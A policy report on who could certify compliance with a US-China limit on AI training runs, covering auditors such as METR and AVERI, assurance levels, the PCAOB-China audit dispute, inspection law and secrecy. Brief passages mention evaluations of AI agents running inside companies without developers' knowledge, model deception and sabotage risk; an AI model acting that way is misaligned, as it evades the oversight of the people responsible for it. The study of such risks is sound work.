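Small specialist organisations have the most relevant experience. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures what AI models can do without human help, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. Most such evaluators rely on both donations and fees from developers. METR takes no fees, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according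 to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It has also tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, without either company's involvement.

The big accounting networks, such as KPMG and PwC, are groups of national firms that share a name and methods but have separate owners. KPMG and PwC both have American and Chinese members. The firms mainly audit companies' accounts, and the audited company pays them. Their accountants could learn to check a register of chip-hours as they would a ledger, but they would need engineers to judge whether a computing job was what the operator called it.

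Inspection companies such as SGS in Geneva and the German TÜV companies check cargoes, factories and products, and the manufacturer or trader usually pays them. The mark of UL, a similar American company, appears on 22 billion products a year. These companies could start counting chips, fitting seals and watching gates almost immediately, but there is no public record of them checking what a frontier AI developer's chips compute.

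### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with dozens of specialists, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

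| Level | Length | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps in safety policy | Anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; chip-use records; staff interviews | Negligence; hand-picked test results | Hidden training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
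| AAL-3 | Years | All models, full chip accounts and any internal decision | Most concealment, including large hidden runs | Rigged monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice visits; several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

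The paper gives a sample AAL-3 finding that chip accounts show no undisclosed training run above the agreed size, which is almost the statement the example task requires. That might satisfy a domestic regulator, but it should not satisfy a rival state, because an AAL-3 auditor assumes that the monitoring equipment works as intended. A company would struggle to rig its meters, chips and supplier's records all at once, but a government could order everyone involved to help. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect that checking an agreement between the United States and China may require AAL-4, which they call "treaty-grade".

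Nobody can yet provide it. In January 2026 the paper judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with existing methods. It suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. AAL-4 would require unusual work, such as destroying sample chips to look for tampering and paying employees who reveal unrecorded computing.

The cost estimate for AAL-4 also looks low. At salaries of $500,000, the roughly 30 inspectors and analysts needed at the example site would cost $15 million a year.

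### What METR has managed so far

The paper counts METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. From February to March 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might run without their developers' knowledge. All four gave METR unpublished information and their most capable internal models.

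METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people interviewed some 15 employees and reviewed data on training compute. That is roughly 28 person-weeks of work. Thirty people at the example site would put in 390 every quarter, about 14 times as much.

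The assessment had some features of AAL-2, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect secrets that might help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. With a neutral intermediary, only the verdict would be public, so readers would have to decide whether to trust the auditor.

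METR has shown some willingness to criticise a company that gives it access. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Both disagreements were about published arguments, and METR did not accuse Anthropic of hiding anything.

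In another pilot, in August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) let AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute test a small Gemini model without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. In AVERI's test, both sides first approved the code. The encrypted questions and weights then went into a sealed part of Google's computers, and only AVERI could read and grade the answers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score. A certifier could use this method to test American and Chinese models without being able to steal them. But the sealed hardware belonged to Google, and a rival state would want proof that the owner had not tampered with it.

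### The dispute over Chinese companies' accounts

The United States and China have already argued over whether foreign inspectors can read private auditors' papers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, wherever those firms are. For years China would not let it read Chinese auditors' working papers, partly on the grounds that they might contain state secrets. In 2021 the PCAOB complained that Chinese authorities said access required a cooperation agreement but kept taking positions that prevented one from being completed or fully carried out.

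Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020. The act has the PCAOB decide whether a foreign government is preventing it from fully inspecting auditors. If so, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, identifies the companies that use those auditors. The act originally required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares after identifying it three years in a row. Congress shortened this to two years in December 2022.

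Chinese regulators signed a protocol with the PCAOB in August 2022. It allowed the PCAOB to choose which audit firms to inspect, read their complete working papers, and interview and take testimony from their staff, according to the law firm Vedder's summary. The PCAOB's chair said there were "no loopholes and no exceptions" (Compliance Week's *'A step in the process'*).

The PCAOB tested the promise at once, sending more than 30 people to Hong Kong from September to November to inspect KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December it announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time, and warned that it could reverse this decision whenever China obstructed its inspections. The inspectors had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed, and the PCAOB published these results in May 2023. That November it fined three China-based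 firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

American officials have since begun to doubt the arrangement. In February 2026 SEC chair Paul Atkins said new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming it (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). The PCAOB still issues reports on Hong Kong firms, and in July it revoked the registration of a small Hong Kong auditor and fined it and its managing partner $60,000 (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*). These cases provide little evidence about access to mainland auditors.

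### Why AI secrets may be harder

China agreed because hundreds of Chinese companies risked losing their place on American exchanges. The PCAOB credited the 2020 law, as Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms* reported. Washington could try similar pressure in AI by making chip exports depend on audits. But the pressure over accounts was only on China, while an AI agreement would also have to persuade American developers to open their laboratories.

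The most sensitive companies could also leave. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would delist from New York. Beijing could therefore open the remaining companies' papers at less risk. A certifier of AI programs could not let the most secret sites withdraw, because a rival would worry about those most.

The inspections were also easier to arrange because the Chinese firms could bring their audit papers to Hong Kong. An AI developer could send job records there too, but not its data centre, and the example task requires meters and reruns as well as records. A laboratory's code is also more valuable to a rival, who could use it to build the same system, whereas audit papers mostly describe past business.

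Still, the dispute produced a structure that an AI agreement could copy. Chinese accountants audited the Chinese companies, and American officials from the PCAOB checked the accountants' work. A local firm could likewise examine each country's data centres, while a joint US-Chinese board read its working papers and redid a sample of its checks. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board to oversee AI auditors within one country. Between rival countries, the board would have to select the sample itself, because a local firm under pressure would show it only the sites that comply.

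### Raids on consultants

China acted against private firms that collected information for foreigners in the same months that it was cooperating with the PCAOB. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses, and detained five Chinese employees. China later fined Mintz $1.5 million for carrying out "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval. The five were free by March 2025 (The Independent's *China frees staff of US consulting firm after two years in prison*). By the time of the fine, Mintz had closed all its offices in mainland China and Hong Kong. Reuters had reported that Mintz looked into possible forced labour in supply chains linked to Xinjiang (Saudi Gazette's *China frees staff of US consultancy firm after two years* (2025)).

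On 8 May 2023, Chinese state television broadcast an investigation of Capvision, a consultancy that paid experts to answer clients' questions by phone. State security officers said Capvision had more than 300,000 listed experts and had received over $70 million from foreign companies between 2017 and 2020. One expert, a researcher at a state-owned company, received six years in prison for passing on secrets. The East is Read's *China publicizes State Security investigation into consulting firm Capvision* translates the broadcasts, which give only the government's side. Capvision responded by setting up a compliance committee, according to Asia Financial.

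Two days after the broadcast, the PCAOB published its first reports on Chinese auditors. American inspectors could question Chinese accountants because Beijing had signed an agreement allowing it, while Mintz and Capvision had no such agreement. An AI auditor would ask engineers about chips, military customers and unreleased models, so it would need written permission from the security authorities as well as the developer. Even with permission, its Chinese employees would be at risk if relations worsened, because they could not leave as easily as their foreign colleagues.

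### The centre that examined Huawei's code

Britain let the Chinese company Huawei supply telecommunications equipment on the condition that British specialists could examine it. From 2010 they did so at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury. The centre belonged to a Huawei subsidiary, as the oversight board's 2021 report explains, and Huawei paid for it. Its few dozen staff held British security clearances, and the head of Britain's cyber security agency chaired the oversight board. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* describes one audit in which the firm found no major concern.

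In its 2016 report, the board was satisfied that the centre had given enough assurance about the risks to national security. In its 2017–18 report, the board could provide "only limited assurance". The centre could not be sure that the source code it examined matched the code running in British networks, because it could not reliably rebuild the running code from the source. According to Li and Soo, the board reported further serious flaws in Huawei's engineering a year later but did not attribute them to the Chinese state.

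The centre's record on independence is encouraging. Huawei kept funding it through several years of public criticism, probably because the company needed the British market and didn't control the board. The technical record is less encouraging, because after about eight years with access to the source code, skilled staff still couldn't confirm that they were examining the right product. An AI certifier would have to confirm the same thing each time it tested a model.

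The inspections also did not settle whether Huawei could stay. In July 2020 Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered the removal of existing equipment by 2027. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers, and British officials expected its future equipment to be harder to assess. An AI certifier could likewise do its work well and still become irrelevant because of a third government's decision.

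### Who pays the auditor, and who can punish it

An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. Auditors that charge no fee can face similar pressure. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the four participating companies could leave the exercise without any announcement, and that its need for good relations with them affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Another evaluator might leave out more without disclosing it.

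If a neutral fund paid the auditor, like the one Georgia and Russia agreed on for SGS, the auditor wouldn't depend on the developer's fees. The auditor should also have to report any developer that withdrew. A larger firm would also depend less on any one client. Rules in other industries treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. To keep a $15 million contract below 15%, a firm would need more than $100 million in yearly revenue. The big accounting and inspection companies earn many times that, and specialists such as METR could work for them as subcontractors.

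Liability is harder to arrange. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002, and fear of a similar fate encourages auditors to be careful. But no firm could pay for the damage if it missed a training run that changed the balance between two nuclear powers. A firm would be more likely to worry about being sued by a developer it had accused, and its lawyers would recommend vague wording. The agreement should therefore protect the firm from lawsuits over honest findings but not over leaks or fraud.

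Governments can also punish a firm through its licence. In September 2024 China suspended PwC's mainland firm for six months and fined it over its audits of the failed property developer Evergrande. The audits were poor, but the penalty also showed every accounting firm in China what the finance ministry could do. PwC's American firm depends on American regulators in the same way. A network with firms in both countries is therefore less neutral than it looks, because each firm answers to the government whose program it would audit.

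| Test | Specialist evaluators | Accounting networks | Inspection companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Strong on models; little experience with chip records | Strong on records; would have to hire AI engineers | Could count chips and fit seals; would have to hire AI engineers |
| Perceived neutrality | Mostly American and British | Members in both countries, each licensed by its own government | SGS is Swiss and the TÜV companies German, but all do business with both powers |
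| Security against espionage | Small teams with limited defences | Used to confidential papers, but hackers got into Deloitte's email in 2016 or 2017 | Used to trade secrets, not to defending model weights |
| Legal authority | Contract only | Contract only | Contract only |

Beijing would have particular doubts about METR, which says it belongs to a consortium of the US standards agency, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and advises the European Union's AI Office. Washington would have similar doubts about a Chinese evaluator.

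No private firm can force a developer to let it in. Financial auditors partly solve this problem by qualifying their opinion, or declining to give one, when a client withholds evidence. An AI auditor could do the same by reporting that it had accounted for less than 68% of the site's chip-hours. That would embarrass a developer that had promised an audit but have no effect on one that never signed a contract, so private firms are of little use against secret programs.

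### A contract before a treaty

An auditor working under contract can start years sooner than an inspectorate created by treaty. AVERI tested Google's model seven months after AVERI launched, whereas the IAEA made its first inspection about eight years after it was proposed. Even the PCAOB, which needed an agreement between governments, had inspectors in Hong Kong within weeks of the signing.

A first contract could cover one American and one Chinese data centre whose owners volunteered. The same inspection company would count the chips at both, and engineers from a specialist evaluator would check three months of job records. They would publish only the share of chip-hours they had accounted for. At the paper's prices for AAL-2, the two audits together might cost a few million dollars.

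Such an audit would show which records two rival companies are willing to open and whether an outsider can understand them, but it would not rule out deception by a government. A treaty body could later take over the contract, the methods and some of the staff. The Chinese volunteer would probably be the hardest to find. Although the Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety framework mentions outside audits, Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese developer that had let an independent tester examine a model before release.

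## What law would let a certifier into American and Chinese laboratories?

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or China requires an AI developer to admit a foreign inspector. A developer can invite one in, but other laws in both countries restrict what it may show a foreigner. A certifier would therefore need three things from each government:

- a duty on the developer to admit inspectors
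- a licence, meaning permission for the developer to show them information that the law otherwise protects
- a power to punish a developer that refuses

A government can provide one of these without the others. The developer could still refuse an inspection if the government issued a licence but imposed no duty. Imposing the duty without the licence would force the developer's engineers to choose between obstructing an inspection and breaking a secrets law.

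Any certifier would have these needs. Suppose a certifier hires a Swiss engineer to check a site like the one in the example task, first in the United States and then in China.

### Before the engineer travels

The certifier would first send both governments the engineer's name. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector and must give those it accepts visas valid for at least two years. In the US, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* requires the president to give great weight, when deciding whether to object, to any reasonable belief that an inspector would threaten the country's security or its "economic well-being", and it bars courts from reviewing the objection. A president could use similar wording to reject almost any AI engineer, because anyone who can understand a frontier developer's records could also help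 its competitors. China could likewise reject a Swiss engineer who had once worked for Google in Zurich.

Chemical weapons inspectors have much of a diplomat's immunity. The host country's police can't arrest them or search their papers, and its courts can't try them for what they do on the job. Without this protection, a government could arrest a certifier's engineer just before an adverse report, or seize the engineer's notes.

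Only governments can grant such immunity, and they normally grant it to other governments and international organisations. An American law of 1945 lets the president extend immunities to an organisation that the United States has joined under a treaty or an act of Congress. President Bill Clinton extended them to the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, in June 1997. China grants immunities to international officials under the treaties it has joined.

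A private contractor has none of these protections. If the Swiss engineer worked for SGS or METR, the contract with the developer would not bind the local police, and a court could order the firm to hand over its files. The two governments could solve the problem by giving the firm's staff the status of "experts on mission", which the UN gives to people who work for it temporarily without joining its staff. Switzerland could also ask both governments to accept the engineer as a member of its embassy, though this would make it harder to claim that the engineer did not work for a government.

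A host can still retaliate against an inspector who has immunity by expelling or sanctioning them. Under the 1998 act, if a court holds the US government liable for secrets that a chemical inspector leaked, the government must impose sanctions on that inspector for at least ten years.

### The votes in Washington

A president could commit the United States to inspections in three ways.

| Form of agreement | Vote needed | Arms control example |
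|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Chemical Weapons Convention, approved 74 to 26 in 1997 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in both houses, though opponents in the Senate can usually force a vote that needs 60 senators | Interim limits on American and Soviet missiles, 1972 |
| Executive agreement | None | Hotline between Washington and Moscow, 1963 |

An executive agreement would be quickest, but the next president could withdraw from it, and it can't override a law passed by Congress. A federal statute bars the president from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or new legislation. Lawyers could argue for months about whether that rule covers a limit on commercial training runs.

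Ratifying a treaty would not by itself give a certifier access to private companies. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress passed the implementing act only in October 1998. An executive order in June 1999 then let the commerce secretary obtain and carry out some of the inspection warrants, according to notes to the US Code on govinfo. International inspectors did not start visiting private American chemical plants until 2000. A three-year delay would be much worse for AI, so Congress would do better to approve the agreement and the inspection law together.

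### At the door of an American laboratory

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that an Idaho plumbing and electrical company could turn away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Court lets inspectors search a few closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers, without a warrant, but frontier AI has no comparable history of regulation. The Court has also held that no agreement with a foreign country can override the Constitution.

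The 1998 act deals with these limits step by step:

1. The State Department authorises the inspection.
2. It gives the owner written notice. For a routine inspection, it should do so within six hours of hearing from the OPCW.
3. The government asks the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason".
4. If the owner refuses, the government asks a judge for a warrant.
5. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors.

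The kind of warrant depends on the kind of inspection. For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government shows, among other things, that the treaty covers the site and that the inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure. The government doesn't have to suspect the owner of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has violated the act.

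That second standard would be hard to meet in AI. Unless Congress had made the forbidden training run a crime, a judge would have no violation to find. Even if Congress had done so, the evidence might be Chinese intelligence that Beijing refused to show an American court. The automatic alarm that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose for abnormal chip use would help only if Congress made an alarm sufficient grounds for an administrative warrant. Unexplained chip-hours may result from bad bookkeeping, so a judge might not treat them as evidence of a crime.

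Other parts of the act would need changing for the example task. At many chemical plants, the government can't get a routine warrant if the site has already had more than one routine inspection that year. A certifier that reports every quarter needs at least four inspections a year, and one that keeps people on site needs a warrant or agreement lasting all year. The act also puts research data off limits unless the convention requires access to it. A developer could say its job logs were research data, so an AI law would have to say explicitly that job logs are open to inspection.

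The act's "facility agreements" would suit AI better. Each one lists which areas, computers, records and data at a site inspectors may and may not examine. An AI developer could use such an agreement to let inspectors see its job register and power meters but not its model weights.

The act also forbids anyone to send samples from an inspection to a laboratory outside the United States. A similar rule for AI would keep copied code and data in the United States, so the certifier would have to rerun American jobs on a trusted machine there. China would probably demand the same rule for its own code and data.

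### Refusal, fines and compensation

US law lets the president refuse any inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention that may threaten national security interests, even if a judge would have granted a warrant. The convention gives governments no such right. If Congress copied this power into an AI law, China would insist on having it too, and each government could then close a site when the other most wanted to inspect it.

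A company has less freedom than the president, because once the government has authority to inspect, anyone who wilfully keeps inspectors out breaks the law. Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $25,000 a day, and anyone who knowingly obstructs an inspection can also go to prison for up to a year. A developer that kept inspectors out for a 91-day quarter would owe at most about $2.3 million, less than 0.1% of the roughly $3 billion that the example site's chips cost. That would be a small expense for a company hiding a valuable model, and a court order to switch off the chips would be more likely to make it comply.

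Under the 1998 act, a company can also sue the US government if an inspector takes or reveals its secrets. Once the company presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the government must disprove it. That could be expensive for the government in AI, where one training method may be worth billions of dollars and rivals may learn of it from former employees. The rule might still make American developers more willing to accept inspectors, because taxpayers would carry much of the risk.

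### Controlled and classified work

Once inside, the engineer could cause a breach of export law just by reading a screen. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Letting a foreigner look at equipment also counts if the equipment reveals the technology. The Commerce Department's rules go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while separate rules for military technology also count earlier citizenships. A release to a Swiss engineer who was once a Chinese citizen could therefore count as an export to Switzerland under the Commerce rules, but to both Switzerland and China under the military rules.

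A list of jobs and chip-hours probably contains little controlled technology, but training code or details of a chip's design might contain a lot. The Commerce Department could let inspectors see controlled technology without a vote in Congress. It could license named inspectors after consulting other departments such as Defense and State, or write a general exception, as it has for exports to the IAEA and the OPCW for their official inspections.

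An exception would last only as long as the department's policy allowed it. According to AsiaOne, the department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in November 2026, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Depending on their wording, such rules could also affect a certifier that reran Chinese jobs on Nvidia chips in a third country. The certifier might then need American permission to check a Chinese program, and Beijing would hardly regard that arrangement as neutral.

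Classified work is more difficult because foreigners can't normally get an American security clearance, and the agency that classified the information would have to approve its release. The certifier could skip the classified jobs, but 10,000 chips reserved for them could finish the forbidden run in about 290 days. After that, the certifier could no longer rule out the run, even if it had accounted for every other chip. The simplest solution is to allow no classified work at a declared site, though that work would then take place somewhere the certificate does not cover.

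### What the June 2026 order allows

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that told several agencies to work with developers on a voluntary framework for giving the federal government early access to some AI models. Participating developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press's *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

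The order would not get the Swiss engineer into a laboratory. It provides for the American government to access models, and it does not mention foreign inspectors or records of chip use. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. They could perhaps pick a foreign testing body, but the order does not exempt anyone from export controls.

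The order also does not require anyone to admit a certifier. Its framework is voluntary, and the text rules out using the section that creates it to justify mandatory licensing of new models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, proposes stricter rules under which developers would need approval for medium-sized training runs. To impose such rules, a president would have to find the power in another law or ask Congress for it.

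### Approval in Beijing

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties, including any that differ from Chinese law. An inspection agreement would probably need its approval because it would conflict with secrecy rules. The committee usually meets every two months and decides by majority vote. It seldom opposes the Communist Party's leaders, so in practice they would decide. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve less important agreements by itself.

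China prepared for chemical inspections earlier than the United States. The State Council issued a regulation on controlled chemicals in December 1995, and the Standing Committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention a year later. China has since received hundreds of OPCW inspections, so its officials know how to bring foreign inspectors into Chinese factories.

A duty to admit inspectors would also be easier to impose in China, because officials can inspect a business without a judge's warrant and the State Council can issue a regulation without a legislative vote. A future AI law could include the same duty. The legislature listed AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

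### Chinese secrets, data and espionage laws

The greater difficulty in China is the licence. Three laws could turn an ordinary inspection into an offence.

| Law | What it covers | How it could affect the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law, revised in 2024 | Secrets about defence, the economy, science and technology, among other subjects | Staff who showed the engineer a classified job log without approval could go to prison |
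| Data Security Law, 2021 | Data stored in China | A developer needs official approval before it gives data to a foreign court or law enforcement agency |
| Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023 | State secrets, and other documents and data related to national security and interests | State security officers could treat unauthorised note-taking as spying |

A neutral certifier is arguably neither a court nor a law enforcement agency, but a developer's lawyers would not want to rely on that argument. If the authorities decided that the developer had given data to a foreign agency without approval, they could, in a serious case, fine the developer up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and close its business. The developer would also need a security assessment before sending "important data" to anyone abroad, and officials have broad freedom to decide which data are important.

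The Data Security Law also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data under the treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. An inspection agreement could therefore serve as the approval, much as the 2022 protocol gave American regulators access to Chinese auditors' papers.

No single Chinese ministry could approve everything. The secrecy administration and the ministry responsible for the secret would have to clear classified material, and the internet regulator handles security assessments for data leaving the country. The Ministry of State Security enforces the espionage law, so its written agreement would matter most to the Chinese colleagues who explained the job log, since they would not have the immunity that the engineer might have.

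### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies involving models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. They accepted comments until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft applies to placing restricted models on computers abroad, but not to letting foreigners use them through websites or apps.

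According to the ministry's answers in Securities Times' *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟修订，增列三大领域40项技术*, the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China. This differs from the American rule on deemed exports. If the engineer read a job log in Hangzhou and left all notes there, the developer might have exported nothing. But Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* explains that Chinese rules define exports broadly, to include trade secrets, technical services and other transfers through economic and technical cooperation. A detailed inspection report sent to Geneva could count as an export, while one giving only the share of chip-hours accounted for would reveal no technology.

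The draft has no exception for inspectors. It offers almost immediate licences for some other purposes, including joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. American and Chinese engineers could perhaps use these licences to develop a common format for chip records. The commerce ministry also promises more help for exports between members of WAICO, the Shanghai-based organisation, when they cooperate on training, shared technology or rules. Beijing could therefore make inspections easier for a certifier linked to WAICO than for a Swiss one.

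Exporters of restricted technology need a licence from the commerce ministry, but no licence is available for technology on the prohibited list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposed prohibitions include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data and of AI agents that serve national defence. If an inspection would reveal any of this technology to people abroad, the two ministries would have to change the list, which they have the power to do.

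Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. According to Securities Times, this applies when they transfer ownership, license the technology for use abroad or come under foreign control. An inspection is not one of these cases, but the ministry can add others by notice.

### Analysis: the least legislation for the example task

A trial at one volunteer's data centre in each country would need no new statute, because the owner would agree to admit the engineer and could end the trial at any time. The Commerce Department and the Chinese authorities would still have to give written permission for anything the engineer would see. The engineer would have no immunity unless both governments accepted an arrangement such as a post at the Swiss embassy.

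A binding system for the example task would need more, though much less than a general AI law.

| Need | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to admit inspectors | A short act of Congress for declared data centres, with administrative warrants that last a year | A State Council regulation for declared data centres |
| Licence to show them records | A Commerce Department exception for job registers, meter readings and supervised reruns | A Standing Committee decision that disclosures under the agreement are lawful, and an exception in the export list |
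| Power to punish refusal | Large fines and court orders to switch off chips, in the same act | Fines and closure orders, in the same regulation |
| Immunity for inspectors | An order by the president, once Congress has approved membership | The agreement itself |

Congress could approve the agreement in the same act, so it would not need 67 votes in a full Senate. In the United States, the duty would be the hardest part to draft, because the Constitution protects a company against its own government. In China, the hardest part would be the licence, because engineers and officials would need to know that the security services would not later punish them for cooperating.

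Neither government is likely to give up the power to turn inspectors away in an emergency. The agreement could allow refusals but require the certifier to report at once that it could not verify the site. A president or a Chinese minister could then keep inspectors out to protect a secret, but would lose that quarter's certificate.

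## Could any certifier keep the secrets it sees?

No certifier could be sure of keeping every secret it sees. Hackers have broken into computers at the United Nations and the IAEA, and Russian officers tried to break into those of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. A certifier of AI programs would hold files worth far more to a thief. It could best protect secrets by seeing less, using equipment that reveals only the answer to one agreed question. Parts of that equipment exist, but nobody has publicly shown that it could withstand the American or Chinese intelligence services.

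### Enough access to convince, little enough to be safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that for inspections to work, the inspecting state must see enough to deter cheating. But it must not learn so much that it would gain more by attacking the other state, or arming against it, than by keeping the deal.

In their model, the need for deterrence sets a minimum level of access. Leaving aside a discount for the future, cheating does not pay if:

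chance of exposure × value of the deal ≥ expected gain from cheating − cost of cheating

Exposure means that inspectors catch the cheat or that the new weapon becomes known. More access raises the chance of exposure, but it also gives the inspecting state better information for a war or an arms race, so there is a maximum as well. The two states can agree only if:

access needed to deter cheating ≤ access the host can safely allow

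If inspections revealed only cheating, the maximum would disappear. In the model, the two states could then always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was.

Inspection is most dangerous for the host when forbidden work looks like permitted work and other secrets lie nearby. Both conditions hold in a data centre, where the same chips may run a forbidden training job, a chatbot and a military program. Coe and Vaynman give an example from between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could count from outside the shipyard, but failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had, which the minister in charge of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

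### Three inspections or seven

The dispute over a nuclear test ban centered on the same problem. Analysts could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake using seismometer readings, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Each visit would give the United States more assurance but also put foreigners inside the Soviet Union.

In August 1960 the United States suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven visits and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account, records that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said more than three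 would be tantamount to spying.

A neutral administrator did not reassure Khrushchev. The draft treaty put a worldwide detection system under a single administrator, but the Soviet side wanted a three-member body. He complained that the American controls would subject his country's defence "to the will of a third party". He was more interested in automatic earthquake recorders, known as black boxes, which Soviet and American scientists had endorsed in September 1962. President Kennedy replied that two or three of them would not be nearly enough.

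In July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out all inspections. According to the Arms Control Association, he had already said that a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water was feasible because it avoided the issue of inspections. The governments signed a treaty banning tests in those three environments.

Fear of spying cannot fully explain the deadlock, since four more visits a year to a country that large would probably have taught American intelligence little. The two sides had also misunderstood each other. Soviet officials believed that an American negotiator had offered two to four inspections, while the negotiator insisted that the offer had been eight to ten. Security officials would have much more reason to worry about a certifier with staff at a data centre all year than about a few inspections.

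### When better analysis makes agreement harder

Daley argues that AI worsens the conflict between proof and secrecy. Even if a certifier collected only harmless-looking records of chip use, an AI system could combine them with power readings, satellite images, job advertisements and chip deliveries to work out when a laboratory runs its experiments or how often its machines fail. The host would also have to consider what future AI systems could extract from the stored records.

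A cautious host would therefore hand over less data. Its rival would then be less certain and ask for more. So a monitor that gets better at catching cheats can make an agreement harder to reach.

Politicians who dislike the agreement can exploit the remaining doubt. During the test ban talks, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so each side could choose the assumptions that suited it. Daley expects similar arguments over the smallest undeclared training run that a certifier must be able to detect.

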